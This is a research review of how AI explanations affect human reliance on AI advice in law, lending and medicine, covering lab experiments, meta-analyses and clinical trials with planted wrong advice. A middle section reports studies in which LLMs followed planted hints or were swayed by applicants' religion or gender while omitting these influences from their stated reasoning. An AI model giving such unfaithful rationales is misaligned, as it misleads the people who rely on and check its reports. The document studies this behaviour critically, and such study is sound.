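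A quoted statute comes closest to letting the reader verify the advice. If a memo quotes a three-year limitation period, the lawyer can look up the section and check the wording. That takes a minute and can prove that the quotation was invented. It doesn't settle whether the claim is out of time, because another statute might govern the claim or an exception might pause the limitation period. The memo may mention neither, so the lawyer still has to look for them.

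If a heat map marks a small fracture that the radiologist had overlooked, she may recognise it at once, much like tracing the route through a maze. A coloured patch over a cloudy area of lung is less useful, because she could already see the cloudiness and the patch doesn't show whether the cause is pneumonia or something else.

A heat map can also show that a system reached its diagnosis for a bad reason. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan and highlights an artefact outside the lung. They think this will seldom help. A system can be wrong for a credible reason, and then the heat map looks fine. When the system is right for a bad reason, the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis, and even if she doesn't, she has to read the scan from scratch.

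Nobody can verify a default score on the day of the decision, because whether the applicant repays depends on events that haven't happened yet. The list of factors lets the loan officer check what went into the score. She can confirm that the applicant missed two payments, for example, and correct the record if he didn't. She may also know something that isn't in the file, such as that he has just started a better job. But two applicants with identical files can receive the same score, and one may repay while the other defaults.

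In such cases the lender can test the system's record by checking, for example, how many of the last 1,000 borrowers who scored about 71 defaulted. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues for putting far more effort into this kind of testing, in which experts compare a system's predictions with established knowledge and real outcomes, and less into explaining opaque models after the fact. It is a position paper and doesn't show that professionals use such records well. Even a good record helps the officer decide how far to trust the score in general, but does little to identify which applicant is the exception.

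#### Learning where a model fails

The verifiability argument concerns a single decision, but a professional may use the same system thousands of times. An explanation that doesn't help a radiologist judge one scan could still help her learn where the software fails. Suppose that on several misread X-rays, the heat map highlights the letter that marks the left or right side of the film. She might learn to distrust the software whenever it highlights that letter, and so catch errors that no single heat map would have proved.

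Fok and Weld accept that explanations may help people learn over time what a system can and can't do well. They compare such people to photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. A radiologist who has learned that her software rarely raises a false alarm might similarly accept its positive findings and scrutinise its negative ones.

This is a serious reply to their argument, and an hour-long laboratory session is a poor test of it. But users can learn only if the errors follow a pattern and feedback reveals them. Doctors sometimes get that feedback from a biopsy or a later scan, but lenders get it late, if at all. The explanations also have to reflect what the system does, or users will learn the wrong lesson.

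### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can help someone check a single answer without being faithful to how the model reached it. Fok and Weld point out that people often reach an answer by intuition and work out the justification afterwards, and that justification can still be sound. A lawyer who confirms that a statute bars the claim doesn't need to know whether the statute influenced the LLM's conclusion. Conversely, a complete list of a large model's weights would be faithful, but no loan officer could use it to check an application.

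An explanation's faithfulness matters when someone relies on the stated reasons further than she can check them. A lender may tell an applicant that he was refused because of his debts, or assume that the next applicant with similar debts will also be refused. Both are mistakes if something else drove the decision.

Reading an explanation carefully won't reveal whether it is faithful. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that faithfulness, unlike plausibility, can be evaluated without human judgement. To test faithfulness, researchers change the input and see whether the output and the stated reasons change together.

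Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered and gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

The other 90% of the reasoning may still have contributed to the answer. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses steps that work together. Similarly, a good doctor who sees five typical signs of a disease would make the same diagnosis if one of them were hidden.

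The results of their test with hints are harder to dismiss. They added a line to the question stating that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others. Patients' notes rarely contain a blunt statement of the correct answer, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat such a statement as an instruction. Still, a doctor who types her suspected diagnosis into the question could get back a medical argument for it, with no sign that her suggestion had shaped the answer. A subtler cue had little effect in another test. When the right answer to every example question was option B, the models rarely chose B wrongly on the next question.

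Reasoning models, which generate long working before the answer, do not always acknowledge the hints that influenced them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. The exact figures are uncertain, because three automatic ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

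In a keyword search, Young found the acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the working-out but only 28.6% of the final answers. This may be the more important result for a professional, since a lawyer who reads only the finished memo would usually miss the acknowledgements. The working-out is also an incomplete record. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research in which probes of models' internal activity showed that the answer was settled early and that the models then kept generating reasoning.

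These experiments planted the influence, so they don't show how often reasoning is unfaithful in ordinary use. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites work from 2025 that found after-the-fact rationalisation on realistic questions without planted cues, at rates that varied widely between models. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which used 150 medical exam questions, concludes that a model's accuracy is a misleading guide to whether its stated reasons are faithful. However, Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a model's written reasoning can help people spot bad behaviour even if it describes the computation imperfectly.

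The clearest example for lenders is *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), in which Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues gave seven LLMs 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They changed one detail at a time and looked for details that shifted the decision but rarely appeared among the models' stated reasons. Five models approved women about two to three percentage points more often than men. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, and two favoured a formal tone.

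Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The rationale for the rejection treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the rationale for the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither rationale gave religion as a reason. Overall, this model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing that sentence flipped the decision.

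The effects are small, and an LLM wrote the altered applications, so some may have differed in more than the intended detail. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that a factor missing from the rationale isn't necessarily improper. But a loan officer who checked either of those two rationales against the file would have found the debt ratio as stated. The lender would have to run matched applications and compare the decisions to discover that religion made a difference.

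## Laboratory experiments on explanations, and the analyses that pool them

An explanation may help people notice when an AI is wrong, or it may only make them more willing to agree with it. To find out, experimenters give one group advice with an explanation and another group the same advice without one. They compare how the groups respond to right and wrong advice. Most participants have been paid volunteers recruited online, and their tasks have required no professional training.

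### Early results, 2020 to 2023

By 2020, many papers had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people. People with an AI did not beat the AI alone in any of the eight results they tabulated. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so anything that made those people agree with it more often would have looked like an improvement.

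Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as its users. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 questions from the US Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with an AI that was right on 65%. Everyone who had the AI saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT, it was an argument of at most two sentences. The researchers prepared these arguments themselves because they found no automatic method that produced reasonable ones.

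On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, compared with 84% for the AI alone. When they also saw highlighting, they averaged 88%. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the answer and confidence score in any of the three tasks.

These averages were flat, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Later researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that explanations persuade people whether the AI is right or wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found those reviews easy. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they would have seen the AI make obvious mistakes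 and may have come to rely on it less.

For the LSAT questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, right or wrong, in the same concise tone. This made the explanations a severe test, because participants had to find the flaw in a well-written argument to reject a wrong answer, much like a lawyer reading a fluent but mistaken memo.

They also tried a remedy in which the display highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer too when the AI's confidence was below its median. For each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors fell in this low-confidence half. People agreed with the AI less when it was unsure, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Even in the low-confidence half, the AI was right on 18 of 25 reviews, so extra doubt could lead people to reject its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

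Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attributed such disappointing results to the choice of tasks. They argued that people have little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. They used mazes, which can be made harder while the explanation stays easy to check. In five experiments with a total of 731 people, a simulated AI named one of four exits, and its accuracy was usually set at 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

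In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which are slow to solve unaided, it reduced overreliance. The same route written out in words ("left, up, right") didn't help at any size. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the part of the route beyond the wall in a different colour, and none accepted a wrong exit.

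Money mattered too. In another of the experiments, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher, as people who delegate sensibly would. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is often a choice about effort, which designers can influence by making checks cheaper. (Buçinca and colleagues had reduced overreliance by forcing people to think harder, but their participants also followed less of the right advice.)

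The mazes were a favourable setting for explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A loan officer reading the reasons for a bad credit score has no comparable flaw to look for.

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested explanations in a simulated radiology task and a version of Coloured Trails, a board game designed for research on decision-making. Explanations did not reduce errors from relying too much on the AI, and sometimes increased them. Yet people with explanations finished faster and were often more accurate. The explanations may have helped people check the AI's advice faster, or they may have made people agree sooner with an AI that was usually right. The second seems more likely, since overreliance didn't fall.

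### Written rationales and divided advice

More recent experiments have tested explanations written by LLMs, which are closer to what a lawyer or doctor now sees. Warren and colleagues tested their fact-checking interface on 208 crowd workers, who each assessed eight claims, half of which the system got wrong. For each claim, participants could use the system's verdict or choose to do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage. Everyone could open the same two source documents.

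| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the source documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Only the differences in the bottom row are statistically significant. People who had an explanation read fewer of the sources, but the experiment found no clear change in how often they accepted a wrong verdict. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. In this sample, people shown the explained verdict accepted both right and wrong answers more often, but those differences were not significant.

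Participants could also avoid a decision without penalty by choosing to do more research, which professionals often can't do. A radiologist, for example, has to report the scan. The experiment doesn't show how much the source documents helped, because every group had them, but it does suggest that people read sources more when these are close at hand. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with the 10% to 28% who clicked on links to outside sites in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite.

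The design may have drawn more attention to the AI than it would get in ordinary use. In a pilot, people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The researchers then changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and added a five-minute limit.

Explanations did improve accuracy in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 240 people in Germany and Austria judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs and specifications, along with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI LLM. The advice was right for 12 of the listings. Half the participants also saw a written explanation. Separately, half saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together.

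| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% | |
| With explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% | 2.9 points |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% | |
| Advice divided by source | 74.7% | 35.8% | 2.2 points |

The explanations improved accuracy because people rejected correct advice less often. They didn't help people catch errors. People overrode wrong advice slightly less often, but this could be chance, and the data are also compatible with a larger fall or a slight rise. The gain in accuracy only just passed the researchers' planned one-sided test.

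Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every AI recommendation, but none of the four groups averaged more than 67%. When participants overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, they can become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often.

Dividing the advice by source had a more worrying effect. When the model reached the same conclusion from the photographs and the specifications, people who could see this followed right advice more often than those who couldn't (80.0% against 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% against 37.5%). When the assessments conflicted, showing the conflict made no difference. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the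 two assessments matched. Both came from the same model and could share the same mistake. A hospital display that reported "scan: pneumonia; notes: pneumonia" could falsely reassure a doctor in the same way.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that their explanations described the AI's reasoning without giving people new evidence about the car. They cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors, because they studied the model and neglected the case. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from an online experiment on classifying prices that transparency increases reliance more readily than it leads people to correct mistaken beliefs.

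Screening proposals is closer to a lender's work. Researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington tested written rationales on this task, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the company Okoone. Evaluators worked without AI, with an LLM's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Their decisions were compared with those of four experts. The recommendation alone brought evaluators closer to the experts, but adding a rationale did not, and this mattered most when the LLM recommended rejection.

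iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press article on what appears to be the same experiment, stresses the ideas that evaluators rejected and the experts would have advanced. As with a refused loan, nobody finds out how a rejected idea would have turned out. Both accounts are second-hand and deserve less weight than the experiments above. The benchmark was also a judgement by four people, so an evaluator who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong.

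### Where explanations have helped

Explanations look more useful in some experiments. In one, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people without expertise inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. Those who had an AI with explanations were more precise than those who had the same AI without them, meaning that a larger share of the products they flagged were defective. Both groups took about 4.5 seconds an image. The AI alone found 92.9% of the defects, so some of the gain may have come from people agreeing with a very good system. But an explanation that people can use in 4.5 seconds is easy to check, and drawn routes helped in the mazes under that same condition.

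Flaws in an explanation can also help people notice that the AI's answer is wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on the AI's wrong answers specifically. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations, or had noticed that an explanation didn't match the source documents. A lawyer could catch a bad memo in the same way if its conclusion contradicted a case it quoted. These checks depend on wrong answers tending to have worse explanations than right ones. The LSAT experiment removed that difference by giving every option an equally polished argument, and better-written LLM rationales could remove it in practice.

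These results fit the verifiability argument of Fok and Weld, who were also among Bansal's co-authors. The fact-checking and used-car experiments test the argument more fairly than the mazes do, because they came after Fok and Weld made it. In the used-car experiment, the explanations gave people little they could use to verify a price, and people got no better at catching errors. In the fact-checking experiment, people could check the documents with or without an explanation, and the explanation added no measurable benefit.

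### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis converts the results of many experiments to a common scale and averages them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 74 studies by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination did better than both when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate. Neither explanations nor confidence displays led to combinations that did better than both.

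This benchmark is demanding. If a doctor's accuracy rises from 70% to 80% with software that is right 85% of the time, the combination counts as a failure because the software alone is more accurate, even though her patients are better off than when she worked alone. The result is a reason not to assume that a human check always improves on an accurate system, but it provides little evidence about whether people should have the AI's help.

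Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on tasks in which people chose between set options. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) In a comparison covering 4,589 participants, people who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help. In another, covering 7,706 participants, explanations added a small gain over the same kind of advice without them. Schemmer and colleagues had found no additional effect of explanations in an earlier meta-analysis of nine articles.

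Haag also found that studies with a higher risk of bias, from problems such as selective reporting, tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average gain across studies.

The type of explanation made no significant difference in Haag's comparison of weighted factors, similar examples, and counterfactuals, which state what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. The choice of explanation may still matter. Vasconcelos and colleagues got different results when they drew a route than when they wrote out the same route, although a classification by content would put both versions in one category. The time it takes to check an explanation may matter more than its type.

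#### Explanations with feedback

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that the 74 studies in Vaccaro's analysis gave people little chance to learn. The typical study lasted one session, with a median of 30 decisions, no practice, and no feedback on which decisions had been right. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback. Berger and colleagues reanalysed all 74 studies and compared results with and without feedback.

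The figures below are Hedges' *g*, the gap in performance between a person and an AI working together and the better of the two working alone, divided by the typical spread of scores. A positive value means the combination did better than either alone. The ranges in brackets have a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the statistical model.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
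| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Among results with explanations, feedback was associated with an improvement of about 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues take this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. That would support a possibility Fok and Weld allow for, that explanations teach people over time where a system fails.

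The evidence for this is thin. The estimate of 0.30 is based on 24 of the 370 results, and its range includes zero. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. The effects did stay in the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each study characteristic that Vaccaro had considered, one at a time.

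A positive value in that table also doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the table compares people who had an explained AI with people alone or an AI alone, not with people who had the same AI without explanations. In Bansal's experiment, where participants got feedback after every answer, people with the AI beat both the AI alone and unaided people in all three tasks. They did so even when the AI gave a confidence score but no explanation, and adding explanations brought no significant improvement.

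Berger and colleagues also examined three studies that recorded each decision. When the task contained useful signals, participants gradually aligned with the AI if it was the better performer. Learning whether to follow a system in general is easier than learning which of its answers are wrong, but a radiologist with good software needs the second skill more. Settling the matter would require an experiment that varied feedback and explanations independently and measured responses to right and wrong advice separately.

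### What an average hides

Most meta-analyses use overall accuracy because most studies report it, but this measure can hide changes in how often people correct the AI. In Mishra's experiment, written explanations raised overall accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and divided advice raised it by 2.2, so a meta-analyst would record two small gains of similar size. But with divided advice, people corrected the AI about 6 fewer times in every 100 chances. The drop with explanations was about 2 in every 100 and may have been due to chance.

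The difference would matter with a weaker AI. If people responded to each display as they did before, but the AI was right on only half the cars, explanations would raise accuracy by 0.5 × 4.7 − 0.5 × 2.3 = 1.2 points. Dividing the advice would change it by 0.5 × 4.9 − 0.5 × 6.1 = −0.6 points. The pooled figure for a display therefore depends partly on how accurate the AI was in the studies that tested that display.

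An average can also combine benefits with harms. Explanations made people worse at handling wrong advice about beer but better at handling wrong advice about books. Drawn routes helped in large mazes and made no clear difference in small ones. If a meta-analysis pooled all of these results, the average might be close to zero, and a reader could conclude that explanations have no effect. Haag's small average gain is much less useful for choosing an explanation for one particular task than for planning to add explanations to every product.

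Researchers could solve part of the problem by publishing each participant's decision on each case. A meta-analyst could then work out how often people followed correct advice and overrode wrong advice. Berger and colleagues call for researchers to share such data and report that few public datasets exist.

However, pooling studies can't correct weaknesses that most of them share. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline that many experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to identify the right response. Accepting wrong advice in such an experiment is weak evidence of bias.

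### Paid participants and professionals

Experimenters often choose tasks because they require no expertise. Vasconcelos and colleagues listed this among their requirements, and Mishra and colleagues excluded professional car dealers and appraisers. Random assignment gives good evidence that a display changed what these participants did, but it can't show whether the display would change what an expert does, because an expert may see things in the case that an amateur can't.

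People who know less about a subject may be easier for an AI to persuade. Among Mishra's participants, those who knew more about cars were more likely to override the AI when it was wrong. In a study of skin-lesion images described by DHInsights, a health-technology publication, people without clinical training were easily swayed when the AI sounded confident.

Experiments can also remove information that professionals would use. Warren and colleagues left out the names of their sources so that familiarity wouldn't affect the results, and participants complained that this made the documents hard to trust. Some relied instead on weak clues, such as whether a document contained statistics. A lawyer would look first at which court had decided a case and whether a higher court had overruled it.

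Professionals have more at stake than crowd workers, but they won't necessarily do better. A 50-cent bonus was enough to make people check mazes more carefully, so a doctor who could harm a patient might check more carefully still. However, a doctor also has other patients waiting and could be sued for overriding the software, pressures that crowd workers don't face.

The experiments are also short. Bansal's participants spent an average of 13 minutes on their 50 reviews, while a radiologist may use the same software for years, long enough that she could learn its weaknesses but also stop looking for them. Romeo and Conti (2025) note in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* that research on automation bias in workplaces that use current AI remains limited.

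## Trials that gave clinicians wrong AI advice

To find out how often clinicians follow bad advice, researchers can show them advice that appears to come from an AI and make some of it wrong on purpose. They then compare how well the clinicians do with correct and incorrect advice. These trials measure overreliance more directly than hospital records, where often nobody knows which advice was wrong.

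### Radiologists and wrong ratings

The usual benchmark is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

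The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. The years of experience come from *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a trade-press report from AuntMinnie.

| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the suggested rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
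|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, an inexperienced radiologist correctly rated between two and three of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Reading times fell as the session went on, possibly because the radiologists were getting used to the task or checking less.

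The gap of 60 percentage points for the inexperienced group is larger than the harm from the wrong suggestions. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. If they would have rated 60% of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions correctly without help, those suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points. The other 20 points would reflect the help they got from correct suggestions and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms.

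Studies that include a comparison group working without AI do find harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who saw inaccurate AI predictions made significantly worse treatment decisions than clinicians without AI. They more often treated patients who didn't need treatment and missed patients who did.

AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence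 reader performance on mammography*. This is the same omission error seen in the flight simulator, but here the professionals' only task was to look at the image. The study was small, and its cases included an unusually high share of AI errors.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, reports a much lower figure of about 7% for automation bias "in its purest form", meaning errors that were unlikely without the AI's input. The real difference may be smaller, because Dratsch's percentages count every wrong rating, including those the radiologist would have given anyway. Time pressure did not make the pathology errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them more severe. With so few errors to analyse, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on frequency.

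### Doctors who had trained in using AI

Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of LLMs would still follow an LLM's mistakes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

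Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half the doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. The doctors didn't have to read the recommendations, and both groups could use conventional reference sources. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored each doctor's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

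Doctors with the original recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the altered set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

The 14-point difference probably understates how much a wrong recommendation affected a doctor who read it. The averages appear to cover all six cases, and both groups had sound advice in three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, they differed by about 28 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the second group may never have seen an error.

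However, the comparison group had good AI advice, so part of the difference comes from that advice helping them. A third group without AI would have shown how much came from the wrong advice misleading the other doctors.

### Errors that nobody planted

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied the mistakes an existing product made on its own. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients, played by an LLM using a set of 40 difficult cases. In 140 consultations, an AI copilot followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons and further questions to ask. In the other 120, the copilot still produced suggestions, but the doctor couldn't see them.

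The hidden suggestions show how often doctors would have made the same mistake as the AI without its influence:

| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's | Copilot visible | Copilot hidden |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| When the AI was right (by subtraction) | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Doctors who couldn't see the wrong suggestions made matching errors 40% of the time, probably because the difficult cases misled both them and the AI. At that rate, about 21 of the 29 matching errors by doctors who saw the suggestions would have happened anyway, and the copilot may have caused the other eight or so. A study that recorded only the first column would have counted all 29 as overreliance, a rate of 57%.

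Even those eight are uncertain, because the adjusted difference was 17 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, which is compatible with no overreliance or a lot of it. The doctors also moved towards right suggestions about as much as towards wrong ones, so there is little sign that they could tell the two apart.

The copilot still helped overall. After adjustment, doctors' final lists of up to three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it. The improvement in the first diagnosis was smaller and not statistically significant. Doctors without the copilot could not look anything up, although they could in a real surgery. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the copilot.

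The copilot appeared to lower accuracy by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter of cases, but this may be a result of how Cusacovich and colleagues measured difficulty. They ranked the cases by how well the unaided doctors had done on them, so a case on which those doctors did well by chance would count as easy and make the copilot look harmful. A real drop would matter because most real consultations are easier than the cases tested.

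### When the results contradict the AI

The trials so far did not require participants to learn from earlier cases. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice over many patients that an AI was wrong, using two online experiments with 105 and 118 doctors.

Each doctor treated 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and saw immediately whether the patient recovered. The AI's labels were unrelated to whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

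At the end, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

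After seeing all 60 results, the doctors in the first experiment also rated the AI's reliability, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. How reliable they thought it was had no significant effect on how they treated the patients. The researchers did not ask for this rating in the second experiment.

Accepting a single wrong answer is often defensible. A doctor who knows nothing about a disease has no better guide than the AI's label when she sees her first patient, but by the sixtieth she has evidence of her own. If she still believes the label, she will repeat the mistake with the next patient, and she won't unlearn it through more practice with the system. This casts doubt on Berger and colleagues' hope that feedback will teach people when to rely on an AI.

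Following the advice also distorted the evidence doctors saw. In the first experiment, an average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 patients in the high group and 17 in the low group. At the programmed recovery rates, she would have seen about 19 recoveries in the high group and 14 in the low group. That difference would make the AI seem right, although it came entirely from her own decisions about whom to treat. To find the error, she had to compare only the treated patients, about 70% of whom recovered in each group.

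That doesn't explain the second experiment, in which about 21 patients recovered in each group whatever the doctor did. Each doctor left about 19 patients in the low group untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, yet the doctors still rated the drug at almost 50 for that group. They may have remembered the patients who recovered after taking the drug and paid less attention to those who recovered without it.

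Some of this behaviour is reasonable. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates could easily differ by 20 points by chance, so a doctor who began by trusting the AI couldn't be sure that its labels were worthless. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and that the participants had no medical knowledge of this disease. These points justify some of the difference between the two groups, but they are less convincing as a defence of rating a useless drug at 68.

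The effect may not be specific to AI. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made the same errors with labels that the researchers had not attributed to an AI.

### Which way the designs push the results

Sánchez objects that the AI suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of tools in clinical use. In Qazi's trial, half the recommendations in the altered set were wrong. Such rates exaggerate how much accuracy a clinician loses over a day's work. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly. If only two suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had responded in the same way, they would have rated about 77% correctly.

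A real tool can therefore improve care even if people follow much of its wrong advice. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading.

But the high error rates in these trials may also make clinicians suspicious, in which case the trials underestimate how often clinicians would follow wrong advice if it were rare. The simulator experiments give this idea little support, because people were about as inattentive when their software missed many faults as when it missed few.

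The estimated harm also depends on which cases contain the errors. The copilot tended to fail on cases that doctors also found hard, so they would have gotten fewer of them right even without its advice. Planting errors in straightforward cases raises the estimate, because doctors would more often have been right on their own. But a planted error may fit the case badly and be easier to spot than a real one.

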